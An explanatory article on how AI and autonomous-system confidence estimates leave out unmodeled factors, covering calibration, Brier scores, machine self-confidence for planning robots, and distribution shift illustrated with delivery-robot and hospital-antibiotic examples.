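# AI confidence estimates that omit unmodeled factors, and how people misread them

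## The assumptions behind a confidence estimate

A confidence estimate is a number or label that indicates how likely an AI system's answer is to be right or its task to succeed. A medical classifier may attach "87%" to a diagnosis, and a chatbot may describe an answer as "fairly certain". Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a university campus. Its planning software has a map, the battery charge, the wheel speed and the usual number of pedestrians. The software simulates the trip many times, varying these values slightly, and shows the dispatcher "95%", the share of runs in which the parcel arrives on time. The software has no variable for ice, so its estimate does not account for the ice on the ramp behind the library this morning.

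Every step of that calculation may be correct, but the 95% is the share of arrivals among trips the software can represent, and the dispatcher wants to know about this trip. An estimate's *scope* is the set of conditions and variables it covers, and outside that scope it carries no information. Ice is an *unmodeled factor* because it affects the outcome but is not among the variables the system represents. The software gives a *conditional estimate*, which is the probability of success given that the model is adequate for the case. The dispatcher needs an *unconditional estimate*, which also accounts for the chance that the model is inadequate.

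This problem arose in forecasting long before it arose in robotics. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls the world inside a simulation "model-land", where every quantity has an exact definition and the equations are true by assumption. Many central banks relied on models that had no financial sector, and Thompson and Smith think this may well have ruled out a banking collapse in model-land before the real one of 2007–08. Such a model cannot represent a banking collapse, so it cannot assign one even a low probability.

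### From the conditional figure to the unconditional one

X is the event that the robot arrives, and A is the proposition that its model is adequate for today's trip. Adequacy is a weaker requirement than truth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision, so Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for predicting electron orbitals.

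Either the model is adequate or it is not, so the ways in which the robot can arrive fall into two groups that do not overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) stands for the probability of X given A. The other term splits in the same way, which gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The planner supplies P(X|A) = 0.95 and nothing else. Suppose that the model is adequate on nine trips in ten, and that on the remaining trips the robot gets through 40% of the time. Then

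P(X) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895

The risk of failure roughly doubles, from 5% to 10.5%, although the corresponding drop in success, from 95% to 89.5%, looks modest. Of those 10.5 points, 6 come from trips that the model does not fit, and better planning inside the model cannot reduce them. If engineers improved the planner until every simulated run succeeded, the robot would still arrive on only 94% of its trips.

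The 0.9 and the 0.4 are invented. In practice both are hard to estimate, especially the 0.4, because it describes conditions that nobody has listed. Knowing only P(A) still helps, because if it is 0.9, the unconditional estimate must lie between 85.5% and 95.5%, whatever the other figure is.

Safety engineers already use the formula in this guarded way. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a component that recognizes stop signs on German roads. The target is a probability below 0.002 that the component misses a sign without giving any warning. If the component never operates outside its intended scope, testing alone can show that it meets this target. It must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop sign images, rather than fewer than 200, because the engineers want 99.99% confidence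 in the result. But the car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Kläs and colleagues put the chance of such an out-of-scope case at 0.0005 and assume that the component fails every time there, since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope. This takes up a quarter of the permitted error, so the error rate that testing must demonstrate falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015.

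### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual test of a confidence estimate is its *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. About 95% of the trips to which the planner assigns 95% confidence should end in arrival. One failed delivery doesn't show that an estimate was wrong, so the test needs a long record of estimates and outcomes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives such a record for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time; when they put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Higher forecasts went with more rain, so the forecasters had some skill, but their probabilities were not well calibrated.

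Brier's paper is better known for the score that now bears his name. In its modern form one takes each stated probability p, subtracts the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference and averages over all n forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. (Brier's original version also added the squared errors for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure.) Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Hoessly also shows that stating a probability that differs from the true one by e adds e² to the expected score. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe, which is the main attraction of the measure. Researchers now apply it to AI systems too, as in *PredictaBoard*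 (2025), which uses it to grade predictions of whether a language model will succeed at a given task.

A known weakness of the score is that it blends calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell cases that will succeed from those that will fail. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that predicts the overall base rate for every case and so has good calibration but no discrimination. Hoessly also warns that a low score does not establish good calibration.

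Suppose the robot's model does not fit one trip in ten, always because of ice. A planner that shows 95% every day then has an expected Brier score of 0.097. Replacing the 95% with the correct overall figure of 89.5% improves the score to 0.094. The improvement is only 0.003, the square of the 5.5-percentage-point overstatement, even though the actual risk of failure is about twice what the planner implied. A planner that included ice as a variable, and showed 95% on dry days and 40% on icy ones, would score 0.067. Most of the difference in score therefore comes from failing to distinguish dry days from icy ones, which adjusting a single overall figure cannot correct.

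### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were writing about catastrophes. Their X is a disaster, and their A is the proposition that the argument in a risk report is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader finds the report very solid and gives it only one chance in a thousand of containing a critical flaw. If there is a flaw, the reader puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so the one-in-a-billion calculation has almost no influence on the answer.

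A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State. One influential paper put the chance of the machine producing a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the derivation's roughly 30 steps had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole would have about a 0.3% chance of being unsound, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. The safety case did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on planets that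 have survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years.

To make P(A) easier to think about, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies that theory to the case at hand, and the calculations extract a number from the model. If errors of calculation occur independently of the other two, then

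P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The calculation, the model and the theory behind an estimate can each be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth.

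The ice on the ramp is the same kind of omission as Castle Bravo. Physicists understand friction well, but nobody included it. This kind of omission is more hopeful because someone could have caught it by asking the right question beforehand, whereas Kelvin had no such question to ask.

Because confidence in the conclusion is the product of confidence in each part, small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated this for a fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. The fragment had only seven components, but they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion.

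A careful author can build some of the chance of error into an argument, for instance by offering a second route to the same point in case one step is mistaken. But Ord and colleagues hold that no argument can fully take into account the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further argument at a higher level, which may also be flawed. The robot's engineers would face the same problem. They could add a variable for "the map is out of date" or "the ground is slippery", and the planner would then produce a better number, but it would still be conditional on the enlarged model. Thompson and Smith argue that from within model-land one cannot even state the possibility of what they call a "Big Surprise", let alone work out its probability.

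Machine-learning researchers have found a similar limit. Many systems report *epistemic* uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's ignorance rather than from randomness in the world. A common method is to train several neural networks separately and measure the spread of their predictions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such measures leave out the model's bias, its systematic distance from the truth, because bias can't be measured without access to the truth. They show the effect on artificial data with a known answer. In one region, the data had almost no noise but followed a curve that was hard to learn. The networks got the curve wrong there in much the same way, so their predictions had little spread and the reported epistemic uncertainty was low even though the error was large.

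A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), accepts that the spread of a calibrated model of this type cannot encode bias, but disputes how much follows from that. It argues that such models can still be trusted locally if their epistemic uncertainty is calibrated. That seems right, but calibration requires data, and a log of dry-weather deliveries can justify trust only for dry weather.

### Two objections

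Doubt about a model should raise an extremely low risk estimate. Ord and colleagues grant that in arbitrary cases the true risk could be lower than the estimate as easily as higher. But they argue that when P(X|A), the probability of the event if the model is right, is one in a billion, practically any value of P(X|not A), the probability if the model is wrong, is larger. Including that second probability therefore raises the total. For the same reason, doubt lowers very high estimates.

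*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) gives a more general reason. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Before anyone ran the model, the sensible estimate was near 50%, and only strong evidence could move it so far. A bug in the model weakens that evidence, so the estimate moves back toward 50%. Alexander notes that this reasoning doesn't apply to a ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players. The ticket's chance of winning is one in a billion before any evidence comes in, and doubts about how the lottery works don't raise it, because if someone has rigged the draw, there is no reason to think they rigged it for this player.

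Only some of this carries over to the robot. An estimate of 95% is high but not extreme, and an unmodeled factor could help the robot, as a new ramp or an empty campus during the holidays might. The unconditional figure drops below 95% only if robots succeed less than 95% of the time when their model fails. That is probably true for ice, but it has to be checked against how robots perform on real pavements. The objection that unmodeled factors can help is stronger for an estimate of 55%. The collider case also supports it, because the bound on the risk fell when the two researchers repaired the argument.

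Ord and colleagues say that their correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when the chance of a flaw is around one in a thousand, which would lower the robot's 95% only to 94.9%. The correction matters for the robot because a small model operating on a campus is wrong about its surroundings far more often than a physics paper is wrong about physics.

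The other objection is that the doubt never goes away, because any new argument may have flaws of its own. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but they argue that progress is still possible because a second, independent argument reduces it. If each argument fails one time in ten, independently, both fail together one time in a hundred. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, giving three arguments about microscopic black holes, each of which mattered only if those before it had failed. The remaining doubt is tolerable once P(X|not A) × P(not A) is small in proportion to the stakes. This reduction depends on the arguments being independent, since two planners that both lack a variable for ice will fail on the same morning.

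Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that one should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

### Probabilities that wait on other events

Some of the doubt about a figure comes from questions that a person could list and perhaps settle. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 1987), a paper from the era of hand-built expert systems, starts from the observation that people dislike giving a probability when it depends on other events whose outcomes they do not know. In its example, a football fan hesitates to state the chance of a win because it depends on whether the league suspends the star player, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. The fan can give a figure for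 each combination, from 0.4 when everything goes badly to 0.7 when everything goes well. The average of these figures, weighted by the chances of suspension (0.6), a dry field (0.7) and a bonus (0.2), is 0.53.

This procedure is called "extending the conversation", and it is useful in practice. At 0.53, an even bet of $5,000 has an expected gain of $300, so it is worth taking, and someone who knows only that number can't tell that waiting would help. A fan who has written out the combinations can see that it would be better to wait until kickoff and decline the bet if the player is out, the field is wet and the bonus has fallen through. In that situation the bet loses $1,000 on average, and since the situation has a probability of 0.14, being able to avoid it is worth about $140.

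A dispatcher who sees only "95%" is in the same position. If the display had read "95% if the paths are clear and dry", the dispatcher could have checked the condition by looking out of the window. The method is limited to events that someone thinks to name. Heckerman and Jimison also note that the questioning could in theory go on forever, and they propose stopping when another round would take more effort than it is likely to be worth.

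Sometimes a confidence estimate depends mainly on the assumed size of a quantity that the model does include. Two days before the 2016 American presidential election, Wang (2016) explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* why the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. The last step of the calculation required an assumption about the likely error of the polls taken together, which Wang had set below one percentage point. At 1.1 points, the forecast became 95%. At 5 points, it fell to about the 60–70% given by the rival site FiveThirtyEight, but Wang could find no precedent for an error that large. Clinton lost. One result cannot show that 98% was the wrong figure, and Wang did publish the assumption and the alternatives. But anyone who took away only the headline number missed the assumption it most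 depended on.

### Three separate faults

When a robot with a 95% estimate fails too often, any of three things may have gone wrong, and they need different remedies.

The first is **poor calibration within scope**. On dry paths with ordinary crowds, which the planner does represent, the robot arrives 80% of the time while the display shows 95%. An engineer can find this error in a log of past trips and correct the scale, as Brier's forecasters could have corrected theirs.

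With **omission**, by contrast, the 95% is accurate on dry paths, and the failures come from ice. More dry-weather data will only confirm the figure. The remedy has to come from outside the model, as a new variable, a sensor, or a separate allowance for the chance that the model does not fit. People can estimate that allowance from field records or expert judgement, though rarely with much precision.

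**Misreading** arises from how an estimate is displayed and how a person interprets it. The manual may say that the estimate assumes dry ground, and the dispatcher may still take 95% as the chance of arrival this morning. Thompson and Smith observe that anyone who treats a model's output as a prediction about the real world is implicitly judging the model to be perfect. Few dispatchers would endorse that judgement if asked. Probabilities can also mislead people in more basic ways. In a survey experiment reported in *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that election forecasts given as a chance of winning confused some potential voters.

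Good calibration can hide an omission. Suppose the engineers fit the robot's display to a full year of trips, including those on ice, and it now reads 89.5% every day. The figure is perfectly calibrated over that year, but it is too low on every dry day and more than double the true rate on every icy one. The yearly average will stay accurate only while the share of icy days stays the same.

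## How autonomous machines compute confidence in their own plans

The delivery robot's 95% came from counting simulated trips. Since about 2016, engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder and their collaborators have developed this procedure into a general method for autonomous vehicles to report confidence in their own plans. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail. Its running example is a truck that has to carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal the cargo. Ground sensors give rough readings of the gang's location. Before each run, a supervisor who knows little about the software decides whether the truck should leave.

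### Markov decision processes

The truck's software plans with a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a task in which a machine makes a series of decisions and chance affects what each one leads to. It has four parts:

- The **states** are the situations that the model can tell apart. Here a state is the position of the truck together with the position of the gang.
- The **actions** are the moves open to the machine: straight on, left, right, back, or stay put.
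- The **transition model** gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the chosen action. In two of the tests, the truck reaches the intersection that the software chose with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends up at a different neighboring one.
- The **rewards** are numbers that rank what happens. One version gives −100 for every step on the road, −1,000 for capture and +1,000 for delivery.

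"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. The state in this model doesn't include fuel, so a gang that has burned most of its fuel in a long chase is identical to one with a full tank.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and a *solver* is the algorithm that looks for a good policy. It tries to maximize the expected total reward,

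V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An exact solver has to go through every combination of state and action. With 45 intersections there are already about 2,000 joint positions of truck and gang, and realistic tasks have far more, so many machines use an approximation. The truck's solver, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out sequences of moves from the current state down to a limited depth.

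### Outcome assessment

V is a poor measure of confidence because it is only an average. A policy that always earns 10 has the same average as one that earns 1,010 half the time and loses 990 the other half, and most supervisors would want to know which one the machine is using. Designers also adjust the rewards until the machine's behavior looks right, so the totals have no fixed meaning. *Outcome assessment* therefore compares the whole spread of results with a threshold that the user chooses.

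In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a simulated robot crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. Debris can push the robot onto the wrong square, and entering a crater ends the task. Each move subtracts 1 point, entering a crater subtracts 100, and reaching the goal adds 100. For each map, the software computes a policy and simulates it 100 times. In each run, it looks up the policy's action for the current square, draws the next square at random from the transition model, and repeats until the run ends. It then compares the 100 point totals with the lowest acceptable total, which is zero in this study.

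The comparison uses two averages over all the runs. If z is the result of a run and z* is the threshold, then

UPM = average of max(z − z*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z* − z, 0)

The upper partial moment (UPM) measures by how much the runs beat the threshold, with a run that falls short counting as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) does the same for shortfalls. The pair comes from finance, where analysts use it to look at an investment's gains and losses separately. The score is

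score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

It goes from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run beats the threshold. (Israelsen and colleagues write it as a logistic function of log(UPM/LPM) with an adjustable steepness, and at a steepness of 1 it reduces to this formula.)

In one of their test cases, half the runs end 25 points above the threshold and half end 5 points below it. UPM is then 12.5 and LPM is 2.5, so the score is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67. The last step converts the score into words. In the grid study, scores below −0.75 are "very bad", scores from −0.75 to −0.25 are "bad", those up to 0.25 are "fair", those up to 0.75 are "good", and anything higher is "very good". The screen would show a score of 0.67 as "good confidence in navigating to the goal". The cut-offs are a matter of choice, and a later aircraft study by the same group starts "very good" at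 0.5, so 0.67 would be "very good" there.

The grid study prints its formula as 2/(1 + e^(UPM/LPM)) − 1, without the logarithm and minus sign of the later version, so the sign needs checking. If shortfalls count as positive amounts, the test case above scores −0.99, or "very bad", although its gains are five times its losses. If shortfalls count as negative amounts, the formula never drops below zero, so it can't produce "bad". The robots in the study reported labels from both ends of the scale, so the printed formula is most likely a misprint and not a fault in the software.

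Even with the right sign, the score is not a probability of success. The test case falls short of the threshold half the time and still rates "good". A policy that beats the threshold by a tenth of a point in 99% of runs and misses it by 20 points in the other 1% scores −0.34, which is "bad". Israelsen and colleagues state that machine self-confidence differs from the likelihood of success. This difference helps a supervisor who cares about the size of the margin, but it also means that nobody can convert "good confidence" back into a success rate.

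The campus robot's software could use the same method, measuring each trip's outcome in minutes to spare. Suppose that 95 of 100 simulated trips arrive on time, with an average of 4 minutes to spare, and the other 5 are late by an average of 6 minutes. UPM is 3.8 and LPM is 0.3, so the score is 3.5/4.1, or 0.85, which the software reports to the dispatcher as "very good".

### Why a missing hazard appears in no simulated run

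The software simulates all 100 of those trips with one transition model. When the simulated robot reaches the ramp behind the library, the software draws its next position from the probabilities stored for that ramp. Those probabilities describe dry concrete, so no run contains a skid. Suppose that on real ice only 40 trips in 100 arrive on time, with the same average margins as before. UPM would be 1.6 and LPM would be 3.6, so the score would be −0.38, or "bad", but the software shows "very good" on both dry and icy mornings.

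Going from 100 simulation runs to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the 95% estimate from about 2.2 percentage points to about 0.2, but the estimate still applies only to dry-weather trips.

A transition model can partly account for an omitted factor without having a variable for it. The truck's probability of 0.7 reflects everything that makes it miss its intended turn, and an engineer could fit that kind of probability to a log that includes icy days. But the model would then average the skids over all the runs and treat each step as independent. Ice persists, so a robot that skids at the top of the ramp will probably skid again halfway down.

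Israelsen and colleagues trace such omissions to *bounded rationality*, meaning that neither machines nor their designers have unlimited information or computing power. Designers therefore have to choose which factors to represent. For the truck, they include its usual movements and the gang's, but they may leave out how unusual weather affects the ground sensors. They may also assume that the truck fits on every road, that it can clear a pothole and that its processor will not overheat, and these assumptions hold in every simulation.

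### An aircraft in two winds

The method does respond to hazards that the model includes. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, tested a more flexible version of it on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-meter wingspan. The aircraft had 60 seconds to fly within 25 meters of as many of six targets as it could. The team's model was a neural network, trained on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control movements, that predicts the aircraft's next state from its current one. The 18 numbers that describe each state include wind, position, speed, battery level, temperature and payload.

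This version, *generalized outcome assessment*, replaces total reward with results that a supervisor might ask about. The software sorts the possible results into ranked classes, for example by number of targets visited, and the supervisor picks the lowest acceptable class. The formula changes slightly to count a run that lands exactly in that class as one step of success. If every run visits exactly three targets, the score for "at least three" is +1 and the score for "at least four" is −1.

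The team simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a constant wind of about 7 meters per second:

| Result (mean, with standard deviation) | Calm | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The labels followed these results. The software would rate the aircraft's chance of finishing with at least 40% of its battery as "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind. It would rate the chance of reaching at least three targets as "very good" in calm air and even in wind. It would rate the chance of reaching the first target within 20 seconds as "very good" in both conditions, although arrival times varied twice as much in wind and some flights reached a target only in the last few seconds. A label can therefore hide a difference that the model has captured.

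These results concern a factor that the model represents. The wind was also steady and the same everywhere, so the results don't cover gusts. The scores summarize the simulated flights, and Conlon and colleagues had no live flights to compare them with. There were also few runs. Even 25 successes in 25 runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 11%.

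The aircraft team also warns that weather changes after takeoff could invalidate an assessment made on the ground. Updating the assessment in flight would be hard with the present software, which took about 47 seconds, most of the mission's length, to simulate a set of flights. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait for a new assessment, as a ground robot can, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

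### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Hutchins and colleagues (2015) coined the term "machine self-confidence" for a machine's report of its own limits. They designed a "Trust Annunciator Panel", a display that alerts an operator to gaps in a machine's perception and decision-making. Designers had to set the panel's values by hand. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out that this requires experts to assign a value in advance for every scenario the machine could meet. Their alternative, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*, computes the values from data that the planning software already produces.

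That saves a great deal of work, but a formula that takes its inputs from the planner can't account for conditions the planner leaves out. An expert who knows the campus can assign a low value to icy mornings even though the planner has no variable for ice.

The framework divides confidence into five factors:

| Factor | Question | Progress by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Has the software turned the user's wishes into the right task? | Partial methods for preferences, none for coverage |
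| Model and data validity | Do the model's predictions match what the machine observes? | Statistical tests for simpler models |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough, given the model? | Formula and simulated tests |
| Outcome assessment | Are the policy's likely results acceptable? | Formula and simulated tests |
| Historical performance | What do past attempts at this task and similar ones suggest? | Ideas for future work |

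Solver quality compares the spread of rewards from the machine's own solver with that from a slower, "trusted" one. A value of 1 means that they perform equally well. On a map with 13 intersections, solvers that searched 6 to 10 moves deep all scored about 1 against a trusted solver that searched 9 moves deep. On a map with 45 intersections, where the trusted solver searched 25 moves deep, depths of 7 and 10 scored only 0.37 and 0.43. A search depth that was ample for the small map was much too shallow for the large one, and computing solver quality can show this before the truck leaves. But a solver that searched just one move ahead scored 0.83 on the large map. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the medium-depth solvers predicted enough danger to make the truck loiter, which lost it points.

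Both solvers work from the same Markov decision process, so comparing them can't reveal that the process omits something. According to Israelsen and colleagues, outcome assessment is trustworthy only if solver quality is too, because it simulates the policy that the solver found. Neither is trustworthy unless model quality is good, because both take the model as given. Israelsen and Ahmed state that they studied these two factors under the assumption that the model perfectly described the task and the software perfectly interpreted the user's intent.

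A poor solver seems to do less harm to the confidence estimate than a poor model. If the model is good, the simulation still correctly forecasts how badly a poor plan will go. The supervisor may blame the task instead of the solver, but will rightly keep the truck at home. If the model is poor, the forecast is wrong, and a better solver may only find a plan that exploits the error more thoroughly.

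So checking the model matters most, and this is harder to do before a trip. The natural test is to calculate how likely the model would be to produce the states, actions and rewards in the machine's logs. The truck has no such logs before its first delivery on a new road network. Once logs exist, they contain only what the software records. Ice on the ramp would appear in them as a series of improbable movements, after the robot had begun to skid. Surprise measures, which flag observations that are unlikely under the model, rely on such signs.

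### The coverage problem

Israelsen and colleagues suppose that fuel becomes expensive and the motorcycle gang changes its tactics. It may give up each chase after a fixed number of steps, or wait in ambush near places that are hard to escape from. The truck's model contains neither tactic, so the gang pursues as before in every simulated run and the score does not change. Giving up would make the delivery easier and a well-placed ambush would make it harder, so it is unclear whether the score is too low or too high. The historical factor could bring in the missing information, but only if this truck or another vehicle had already met the new tactics on earlier deliveries.

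To find the gap beforehand, engineers would need to measure *coverage*, which is whether the model's states, actions, transitions and rewards include everything relevant to the task. Israelsen and colleagues place coverage under alignment with user intent, along with *correctness*, which is whether the model ranks outcomes as the user would. Engineers have some tools for correctness, such as methods that infer a person's preferences from observed behavior. Israelsen and colleagues report no technique that answers the basic questions about coverage.

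It does specify that such a measure should rise when engineers add a relevant state and fall when they remove one. The measure should also be the same for any two equivalent models of the same task, and every task has infinitely many such models. Israelsen and colleagues speculate that formal verification or machine learning might eventually supply a measure, and that language models could help by asking users about their goals.

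The first of these requirements is hard to meet. To tell whether a new variable is relevant, someone has to know how it affects real trips, and a model has no information about a variable it lacks. Asking users would catch the omissions they can name, as Heckerman and Jimison's questions did for the football fan. But it would only compare the model with the user's idea of the task, so if the dispatcher hasn't thought of ice either, the model's coverage will look complete.

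Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework inherits blind spots to "unknown unknowns" from the statistics it uses. Much of the data behind its factors comes from the machine's own model of the task, and they write that a machine can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". Their work on decision-making largely assumes that perception is accurate, so a truck whose sensors place the gang on the wrong street could still receive a high score. The formulas also need a model that can simulate whole tasks. Some learning systems choose actions without such a model, which makes full predictions of the outcome much harder to obtain.

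Designers could instead write an assumption checker for each assumption in the design, a routine that tests during operation whether the assumption still holds. Israelsen and colleagues see this as complementary to their approach but doubt that it could be complete. A sophisticated machine may rely on a huge number of assumptions, checking them could take more computing power than planning, and designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. Their method evaluates the combined effect of the assumptions on the outcome. This works when a bad assumption changes the simulated results, such as the assumption that a shallow search is deep enough. If the simulation makes the same assumption as the planner, such as that the ground is dry, the score is the same whether or not the assumption is true.

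The framework currently reports confidence but does not change the machine's behavior in response. The Competency-Aware Machine Learning program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, restricted its scope in the same way. The supervisor must therefore decide whether to act on a low score or doubt a high one, and a label such as "good" gives a supervisor little to check. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of a much fuller statement, that the truck can avoid the gang on a particular road network over a range of 80 km, with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, while the ground sensors operate between 0 and 30°C. A supervisor could compare that temperature range with the morning's forecast, but the statement does not cover ice on the road.

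## Why calibrated predictions fail when conditions change

The delivery robot's planning software simulated no trips with ice. In contrast, when a model learns from records of real cases, its figures reflect any effect that icy days had on the outcomes, even though nobody recorded the ice. But those figures depend on how often ice occurred when the records were made, and ice can later become more or less common.

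The most common model of this kind is a *classifier*, which takes inputs such as an image or a set of blood tests and gives each possible label a score. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest probability serves as the confidence estimate. These raw estimates are often too high. Engineers therefore keep some labeled cases out of training, group them by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of cases that the classifier got right. They then adjust the scale until the two agree. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is the expected calibration error,

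ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total.

Calibration on held-out cases uses only the number of errors among them, not the reasons for those errors. The result carries over to new cases from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and the same chance of each outcome for any given input. Held-out data from last year can't show whether this year's cases come from the same distribution.

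### A hidden condition

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to predict, from blood tests and vital signs, whether the standard antibiotic will cure an infection. Some patients have a resistant strain of the bacterium, but the hospital does not test for resistance, and the readings look the same for both strains. For patients with one particular set of readings, the classifier predicts a cure. That prediction is right for 95% of those with the ordinary strain and 50% of those with the resistant one.

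In the held-out records, 10% of these patients had the resistant strain, so the share of correct predictions was

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

and the engineers set the confidence at 90.5%. The next winter, the resistant strain spreads to 40% of patients. The share of correct predictions is now

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The classifier still reports 90.5% because it calculates the figure from the readings, which look the same as before. The antibiotic now fails in 230 out of 1,000 patients, while the figure implies 95 failures.

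More generally, if q is the share of patients with the resistant strain, accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45q. Each ten-point rise in q lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. If the resistant strain died out, accuracy would rise to 95% and the reported figure would be too low.

As with the robot's yearly figure of 89.5%, the omission did not harm calibration on average as long as q stayed at 10%. A pharmacist could have used the 90.5% to decide how much of the second-choice drug to order, and another thousand records from the same year would have confirmed it. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a model includes everything that matters, because a model that omits important factors would also have one if those factors had stayed about as common as before.

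Monitoring a model's inputs can miss this kind of change. A common safeguard is to compare this month's inputs with those in the training data, but in this example the two would look the same even if every patient had the resistant strain. Monitoring the outputs would not help either, because the classifier calculates them from the same readings. The change would appear only in the outcomes. Among 50 treated patients, the hospital would expect about 5 failures but have 11 or 12, and it would notice the difference only if someone recorded the results and compared them with the predictions.

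Many hidden conditions leave some trace in the data. If the resistant strain caused slightly higher fevers, its spread would raise the temperature readings, and a sensitive monitor might detect the change.

### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in their meaning

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. With X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) defines two standard types. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the chance of each outcome for given inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. This happens if the hospital starts to admit more elderly patients and the antibiotic works as well as before for patients of each age. In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y),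 stays the same. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but its symptoms are the same.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X) itself, so the same inputs now imply something different about the outcome. The resistant strain causes a shift of this type:

P(cure | readings) = (1 − q) × P(cure | readings, ordinary strain) + q × P(cure | readings, resistant strain)

Only q changes, while the two probabilities on the right stay at 0.95 and 0.5. But a model with no variable for the strain can represent only the left-hand side.

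The type of shift thus depends on which variables the model has. If the laboratory recorded the strain for every patient, the same epidemic would be a covariate shift, because one value of an input would become more common while the cure rate for each strain stayed the same. *When Shift Happens* (2025) traces most distribution shifts to a change in some unobserved variable. If that variable affects the outcome only through the inputs, the result is a covariate shift. If it directly affects both the inputs and the outcome, all of these types of shift can occur at once. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) shows that in a linear version of this problem, the best model differs from one environment to another.

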